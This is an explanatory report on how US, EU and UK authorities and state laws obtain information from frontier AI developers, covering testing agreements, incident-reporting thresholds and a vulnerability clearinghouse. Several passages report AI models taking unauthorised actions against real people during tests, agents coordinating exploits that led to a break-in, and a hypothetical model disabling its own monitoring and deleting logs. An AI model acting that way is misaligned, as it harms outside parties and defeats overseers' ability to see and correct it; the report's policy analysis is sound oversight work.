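On September 10 a Commission spokesperson said that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5. The agency already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received access to GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

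The Commission gained the power to demand access to models under the AI Act on August 2, two months after Anthropic's offer but before ENISA got access. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped. Some of the delay may have been outside Anthropic's control, since the May 13 letter to Cairncross cites reports that the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access to Mythos.

A government that gets access to a model may not get access to what its developer has already found with it. By June, the EU had made only limited progress in getting details of the flaws that Mythos could reveal, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. ENISA can use the model to search for flaws, but it may spend time rediscovering ones that Anthropic has already found.

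Financial authorities wanted to know about weaknesses in banks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, asked Anthropic to brief the board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies. The planned audience included finance ministries and central banks, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*. One briefing could therefore reach many governments that had no agreement of their own with Anthropic.

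A British parliamentary committee has shown that a voluntary questionnaire can get answers quickly. In September 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee sent 12 questions about AI in finance to each of six firms, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, Hillier (2025) told Anthropic that the committee would publish both the letter and the reply. The answers were public by October 9 (Treasury Committee, 2025). But the questions were about general effects on the industry, which a company can discuss publicly with little risk. The committee's June 2026 letter about frontier models went to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

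### Standing questionnaires and a duty to cooperate

The main permanent questionnaire for AI developers comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct, and in February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened an accompanying reporting framework. Developers answer questions in seven areas, and the OECD publishes the replies without verifying them. Some questions cover how a developer protects its systems from cyber and physical threats, whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities and incidents, and whether the developer rewards people who do so responsibly.

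The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), examined replies from 20 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, but Meta and xAI did not. The OECD found that practices varied widely and were generally more developed at large technology companies. Participants answer the same questions publicly, so readers can compare companies. But the questions are mostly about procedures, so a developer could describe its security testing accurately without disclosing that its newest model could now write exploits.

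Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. It listed nine areas for the policies to cover, including the security of model weights and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published policies before the summit. There was no penalty for ignoring the request, but a company that did so would have stood out while ministers and the press were paying attention.

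Japan's 2025 AI promotion act requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, and it directs the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. The act sets no penalty for refusing to cooperate, so a developer that ignored a government inquiry could breach the act without being fined.

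## What do voluntary agreements with the US government ask developers to hand over?

The agreements mostly ask for the models themselves. Under agreements with the Commerce Department and an executive order of June 2026, developers can let government testers use a model before its release. A clearinghouse at the Treasury collects information about software flaws, and six companies have promised President Trump that they will have their safety controls audited. None of the published terms requires a developer to tell the government when one of its models breaks into someone else's computers. The administration's Super Intelligence Force tried to fill that gap in October by telling the labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

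### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. In return, it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The companies therefore got some free expert testing, whereas ONCD's questionnaire offered them no such definite benefit.

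On May 5, 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

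Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, such as writing an exploit for a stranger. If the public version scores low on a test, it could be either because the model can't break into a network or because it refused to try. Officials need to measure the model's abilities separately from its refusals, because an attacker who gets around the safeguards can use those abilities in full.

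The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. That presumably lets testers use attack methods or targets that the government wouldn't show to a company. But NIST has announced no minimum notice before a release, no required set of tests and no penalty for a developer that withholds a model. The 2024 announcement covers "major new models" without defining "major".

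### The executive order, step by step

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 created a separate route for models with strong cyber skills. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the agencies 60 days to set it up. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the military's code-breaking and electronic spying agency, were in charge. They had to consult the Commerce Department, but the order does not mention CAISI, the office with the most experience of testing these models. The process has four steps:

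1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials as appropriate.
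3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to the government's use.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

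The 30 days come before the partners' early access, not before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and power companies on November 1 and to everybody else on December 1. Government access could begin on October 2, two months before the public release.

A developer can decline at any step. Section 3 also ends with a clause that bars reading it as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause applies only to that section, so the government keeps its other legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic suspend two models, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a court filing by a lawyer at the nonprofit Protect Democracy.

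Classifying the benchmark is reasonable because if developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just under the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which skills worry the NSA. But outsiders can't tell why a model was released without a review. It may have scored below the threshold, or its developer may never have asked for a review. Developers can't work out for themselves whether a model falls below the threshold either, although the agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate".

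The signed order was nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), but there were two notable differences. The length of government access changed, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final order also added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult.

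Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. It could also harm security, because banks and hospitals might have to wait longer for a tool that finds flaws in their systems. However, while testers can run an automated benchmark in days, they need much longer to try new lines of attack and check by hand whether the model's successes are real. Either figure would have been a maximum, so a developer could offer the government one week and still be within the order.

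### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished on time, and on August 4 officials presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the framework's contents from press reports and people familiar with the process.

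By these accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either criterion. A mixture of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. The government would hold each model in a high-security environment and log access in detail. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If he is right, the framework would restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model for up to a month. If the word means government employees, the limit is an ordinary security precaution.

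Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. This lets testers examine roughly what customers will get, and the company doesn't have to submit the same model several times. But the company may have been using earlier versions internally for months before officials see the model. By then it has also announced its plans and has customers waiting, which gives it a strong reason to dispute bad test results.

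Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. This excludes the Chinese models that most worry US officials, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although these companies would be very unlikely to send unreleased models to the NSA anyway. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight developers. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, while others might be glad to avoid the review.

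The critics disagreed about what was wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw a "de facto licensing regime" forming in private. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work publicly and was co-sponsoring a bill to that effect. El-Mallawany's declaration also cites Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, who argued in August that the government should build public, standardised testing tools because trust in the tests matters more than any risk from disclosing them.

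Taylor's argument is weakest for the cyber benchmark, which developers could train their models to pass. It is much stronger for the rest of the framework, because a developer gains no unfair advantage from knowing which officials take part in a review, how a company can appeal or how long the government keeps a model. Publishing those terms would also help settle whether Thierer is right, since a company that can decline without consequences doesn't need a licence.

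The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's cybersecurity agency because both depend on companies for access.

### What the lawsuit has uncovered

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. The group also requested the terms, the companies and the legal authority for the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search. On September 1, the group sued ONCD, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office, according to *Uncovering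 the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

The government soon released 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the clearinghouse terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found in those categories, totalling 60 pages. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

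The government had to describe each record it withheld. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small website called Bot Mutiny, links to the government's letter and index. It lists a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 records, nearly all emails, told AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The officials who prepared the index said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD.

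So developers, or somebody acting for them, have been handing over customers' names as well as models. The first of these messages is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework was ready, so officials were clearing partners while still writing the rules. The word "cleared" also suggests more government control than the order's wording, in which the two sides "collaborate" on the choice of partners.

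The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security, which protects only properly classified records. But according to El-Mallawany, the White House had reportedly acknowledged earlier, in August, that the framework was not classified. It may have classified the document later. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

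The government responded to the group's question about legal authority by pointing to a May 24 draft of the executive order, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It withheld that draft too. The question matters because an agency needs little legal authority to accept a model that a company freely offers, but would need much more if companies believed they couldn't refuse.

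### What testers can learn from a model

A questionnaire gives officials a company's description of its model, while access to models lets them run the same test on several companies' products and compare the results. If a model finds a flaw but fails to exploit it, they can also give it a hint, more time or a software tool and see which one helps. Even an honest company couldn't report these results if it had never run the same tests.

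Access can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so the totals are a poor measure of which model is more dangerous. The testers had given both models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. The tests produced valuable evidence, but they also affected people who had no part in them.

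Testing a model would not answer many of ONCD's questions. Testers can't learn from a model how fast its developer repairs flaws, which suppliers the company depends on, or who has obtained access without permission. They also don't see how customers use the model after release unless the company shares its records. As the EU found with Mythos, officials may receive a model without the list of flaws that its developer has already used it to find.

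Pre-release access also comes too late for some events. Nolan summarises an account of an August conference talk in which OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in back to early May. Agents working on security tests of an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and eventually shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Under a framework that asks for launch-ready models, government testers would not normally have seen that model in May. They might never see a model that its developer plans to use only internally.

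### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) of the same executive order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning, so that two companies don't unknowingly search the same program, and looks for flaws itself. It also checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to repair first, and helps distribute the patches.

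Developers would have to tell the clearinghouse what they are scanning, so that it can prevent duplicate scanning, and give it enough technical detail to reproduce and check each flaw. Both kinds of information are sensitive, and a single leak could expose many unpatched flaws at once.

The administration announced the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline for forming it. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described it as already operating, with open-source software providers taking part. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had begun taking in and prioritising flaws from across industries and coordinating checks of scans. It seems to be operating, but the statement gives no figures for flaws received, confirmed or repaired, so outsiders can't tell how much it does.

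The number of flaws repaired would be the most useful figure, given the backlog Jack Cable described to Congress in June. A clearinghouse that collects reports faster than volunteers can write patches would lengthen that backlog, though it might help volunteers fix the worst flaws first.

Companies also had little information when deciding whether to join. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) said it was unclear from the launch announcement how companies would join or how the government would protect what they sent. The October index of withheld records includes no terms of participation. If there are no written terms, companies are relying on trust, and GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concluded that the project's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough. Companies also have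 alternatives. The law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) noted in September that states and private groups were setting up their own ways to share AI-discovered flaws.

The legal protection for sharing was also uncertain. GOLD EAGLE appears to rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share threat information and was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it. El-Mallawany quotes a senior White House official who told reporters in July that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

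The clearinghouse is for software flaws, not incidents. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company through an unknown flaw, the developer could report the flaw to GOLD EAGLE without explaining how the flaw was found.

### What developers tell one another

Developers have another channel for early warnings, but it runs mainly between companies. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks from frontier AI. Six of them took part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories of information:

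- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in the AI models themselves, such as a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) or training data that somebody has poisoned.
- **Threats** from people who try to gain access to models or manipulate them, including who they are and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning skills that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber attacks, and acting autonomously.

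"Vulnerability" has a narrower meaning in the Forum's agreement than at the clearinghouse. A trick that makes a model write malicious code belongs in the agreement's first category, but a flaw that the model finds in a web browser does not. The third category comes closest to the government's main worry, because one company could use it to warn the others that its newest model can now write exploits.

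Recipients can use the information for nine listed purposes, all limited to safety and security. They include detecting threats, designing tests, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and repairing the company's own systems. A developer that learned about a rival model's hacking skill could build a test for that skill, but could not use the information to make its own product better at hacking. These limits help persuade competitors to share information. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

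After the first year, the Forum reported that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gave no examples that outsiders could check. The government was not a regular participant. The Forum was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners", though each member could still brief officials on its own.

The Forum is cautious because companies would share less if telling each other about a problem triggered a legal duty to report it. It advises governments to keep this sharing separate from mandatory reporting. The concern would be a serious obstacle to including a regulator, but less so for CAISI, which tests models and doesn't fine anyone. CAISI could probably receive some of the same warnings if it accepted the same limits on use, but for now six competitors may know about a dangerous capability before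 any government official does.

### Promises about internal controls

On September 29, after break-ins by AI models over the summer, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to monitor themselves more closely. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Later White House statements list xAI under its owner, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum's pilot, did not sign.

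The Accord calls for four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber risks, and stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

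*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open writing the measures into law later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

At first the Accord had no dates. On December 3 the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies, and the White House then published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lays out:

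| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene the board's independent committee to check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

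The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may start work without standards to measure the controls against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to hold a board meeting is even weaker, because the White House says the companies "will aim to" hold it, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The roadmap is the only item the companies have agreed to announce.

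Officials can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they would learn far more from the auditor's findings. Someone with access to a developer's logs could establish how often its models had left their authorised environment and whether anyone had switched off the monitoring. Casar asked Anthropic and OpenAI about both and did not get full answers. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, and the published commitments do not include sending the government a copy of the report.

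## What must developers report under US state laws?

California has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. All three laws define these incidents the same way, and three of the definition's four categories cover only events that have killed or injured someone or caused enormous losses. A developer therefore wouldn't have to tell any of the three states that thieves had copied its most dangerous model unless the theft caused such harm. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house, and officials may learn more from these than from the incident reports.

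### How the three laws compare

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported.

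New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both use California's thresholds for computing power and annual revenue. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

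| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer, if the model is at least partly in New York; academic research is exempt | Any frontier developer |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; published safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
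| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | Same | The first three; the state's form also covers internal use |
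| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report an incident, but none of the laws sets a penalty for failing to do so. The penalties for large developers are modest. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would face a penalty of at most 0.2% of its annual revenue in each state for a first unreported incident.

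The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company might investigate for three weeks before it concludes that it has one and the deadline starts to run. Illinois's 72 hours begin as soon as the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. New York's law lists two starting points, joined by "or", without specifying which applies. All three states allow developers to amend their reports but don't require it, so officials may receive only what the company knew in the first few days.

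New York's law is the only one of the three that limits its main duties to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 has no such limit. This makes little difference for released models, because people in New York will use them. But if a company kept a model in-house in San Francisco, New York's law might not require a report about it.

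### The definition, category by category

| Category | Harm needed before a report is due | How a cyber attack could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | A death or bodily injury | Hackers break into the developer, and someone is hurt as a result |
| A catastrophic risk that turns into harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
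| Loss of control of a model | A death or bodily injury | The model's attack hurts someone |
| Deception of the developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | The model breaks into its own monitoring system and hides what it did |

A single injury, even a minor one, makes an incident reportable in the first and third categories, but financial loss alone does not. A developer must therefore report a theft of weights that leads to one broken wrist, but not a theft that leads only to $900 million of damage to computers.

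The second category depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The damage from a single incident must exceed one of the two figures, and the model must have contributed to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The part about human oversight covers cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

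Three unconnected attacks that each did $400 million of damage would not count, because none exceeds the threshold alone. The damaged property can be intangible, so destroyed data might count, but a fall in the victim's share price doesn't. The laws don't specify whether revenue lost while a company's computers are down counts, though this can be the largest cost of an attack. The laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government and information people could easily have found elsewhere.

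Only the fourth category can apply before anyone suffers harm, but an event must meet all of its conditions. One is deception by the model, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* is hard to establish, because the model may simply have used every available means to finish its task. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and the developer has to decide whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

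The 24-hour rule for emergencies applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In most cases, someone must therefore already have been hurt before the law requires an urgent warning that others are at risk.

### Two invented cases

Suppose that in March 2027 a foreign hacking group copies the weights of an unreleased model that can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview can. The developer discovers the theft the next day, and nobody has been hurt so far.

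The first category doesn't apply because no one was injured. The weights may have cost more than $1 billion to produce, but people stole them, so the model didn't cause the loss and it isn't legally a catastrophic risk. The developer has arguably lost control of a copy, but the third category also requires an injury. No model deceived anyone. The three laws therefore don't require an incident report.

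Suppose that in June the thieves use their copy of the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer must now report the theft if it finds out that its model was used. It may not find out, because the thieves are running the model on their own machines and the developer has no record of what they do with it. A report in March would have given officials three months to warn hospitals.

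An employee might tell the state sooner. California and Illinois forbid companies to punish staff who manage such risks for going to the attorney general or a federal authority. To be protected, the staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53's chapter on employees defines a critical safety incident more broadly, so stolen weights count if the theft leads to property loss. But the chapter uses that definition only to identify which employees it protects, so it doesn't change what the company itself must report.

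In the second case, a model reviewing code for its developer finds a previously unknown flaw in a login program that many banks also use. If the model tells the engineers, the developer has nothing to report, as with the file-compression library in the earlier example.

If the model uses the flaw to switch off the monitoring of its own work and then deletes the log entries, the fourth category may apply. The developer's engineers might say that a model able to do this could also hide a major attack, while its lawyers might reply that the episode affected one internal tool for an hour. Either view seems defensible under the statute. Even if the company did report, its short description could leave out the name of the login program, in which case the banks would learn nothing useful from the state.

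### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large developers must normally send California a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. These summaries are more like answers to a questionnaire than incident reports, because they are due whether or not an incident has occurred. A developer can set another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York and Illinois impose nearly the same duty, but developers there need the state's agreement to change the schedule.

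The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model and its accompanying public reports are released. Lawmakers originally wanted developers to publish their internal risk assessments, but settled for confidential summaries, which companies submit through the same California Cybersecurity Integration Center portal as incident reports.

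In the first case, California might have learned from the company's previous summary that the stolen model could write exploits and that the company had restricted which employees could use it. Answers to ONCD's known April questions would not have revealed this. A developer also risks a penalty of up to $1 million for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.

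Unlike a questionnaire, the law doesn't specify which skills a developer must test or how much detail the summary needs, so officials may struggle to compare two companies. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, the company has an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all. California partly closes this gap. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses risks from internal use, and it can face a penalty for breaking that framework, although it writes the framework itself.

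The summaries may also stay with the office that receives them. The laws in California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but don't expressly allow them to share the summaries. New York's law allows its office to share both. From January, New York could therefore tell a federal agency about a dangerous in-house model that California had known about for months.

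The summaries are also hard to check. California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits that cover the summaries and the safety framework. Incident reporting is in a different section of the act, so the auditor won't necessarily check whether the company reported every incident.

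### Is the threshold too high?

To answer opponents' concerns, lawmakers narrowed some categories in SB 53 to events that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the committee's analysis. The committee still listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents in September 2025, while Anthropic supported the bill. New York also cut its penalties, which had been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. But New York's final law has a stricter definition of critical harm, lowering the threshold from death or serious injury to at least 100 people, in an earlier text from the State Legislature, to more than 50.

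A high reporting threshold saves work for both developers and the emergency office that receives their reports. Models often break rules during testing without hurting anyone, so with a lower threshold the office would need AI specialists to pick out the few cases that matter. A broad rule might have produced 19 overlapping reports about the British institute's July tests alone. Reporting also takes developers' time when their engineers may still be trying to contain the problem. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation.

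That approach depends on receiving some evidence. Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers report only mass casualties and huge losses, officials will learn little they wouldn't have known anyway. The definition is also circular, because officials may need the facts in a report to work out whether the event was reportable. Arnold and Llerena argue that because the required report is very short, the law could cover many more events without burdening anyone much. They would keep narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures.

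The objection is slightly overstated. News of a billion-dollar attack would reach the government quickly, but officials might not know that an AI model had carried it out, or whose model it was. A report could give them that information, and could also draw attention to a single injury that the press had missed. But the developer wouldn't have to report how long it took to notice the problem or whether similar events had happened before, which are among the details Arnold and Llerena most want.

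The injury requirement is hardest to defend for stolen weights. Such thefts should be rare, so removing the requirement would add very few reports. A developer that discovers a theft also doesn't need to make fine judgements about deception or catastrophe. Near misses are harder to regulate, because lawmakers would have to decide which of many small failures in testing deserve attention. GovAI recommended in September 2026 that the rules cover near misses anyway, including those that happen during training, evaluation and internal use.

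New York can improve its reports the most without a new law. Its office can write rules and consider requiring more information after an incident, though it probably can't change the law's definition of an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department invites comments on those three terms on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

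### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

No federal measure appears to have displaced these state laws as of early December 2026. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the White House issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Illinois passed its law after the order was issued.

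SB 53 does not apply where Congress overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. California might therefore lose its right to a report if a defence contract barred a company from telling anyone about a failure. It is less clear whether a voluntary testing agreement would count as such a contract.

All three states also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state has approved it as at least equally strict. The standard can be a guidance document. A developer that chooses federal guidance and then fails to follow it violates state law, so a state could enforce guidance that is voluntary at the federal level. Illinois accepts only a federal standard that also requires independent audits, and New York requires copies of the reports.

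The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would set a lower threshold for reporting than the state laws. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and one of those three is unauthorised access to model weights. Under the bill, the developer in the first invented case would have had to report the theft in March. The bill would also create licensed outside assessors for the largest developers.

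## What must developers report in the European Union and other countries?

EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and it also lets the European Commission send them questions that they must answer. The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. By October it had reportedly demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems. The EU's reporting duty covers serious harm to property without California's billion-dollar minimum, so it applies to many attacks that the US state laws leave out.

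### The standing duty to report

The duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's economy and society. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act should cover more models.

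The provider must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring it until a year later.

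A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm, which the law firm Latham & Watkins lists:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't say how much property damage is serious, but a theft of model weights that led to $900 million of damage would almost certainly qualify. California's law leaves out such a theft. The word "indirectly" in the definition probably also covers an attack in which a hacker used the model as a tool, which California's human-oversight condition could exclude. The provider would still have to find out that its model was involved.

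The infrastructure category is narrow because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, and engineers eventually restore most systems after a cyberattack. A two-day power cut might be serious but reversible, in which case the provider would have to report it only if it led to another reportable harm, such as a patient's death.

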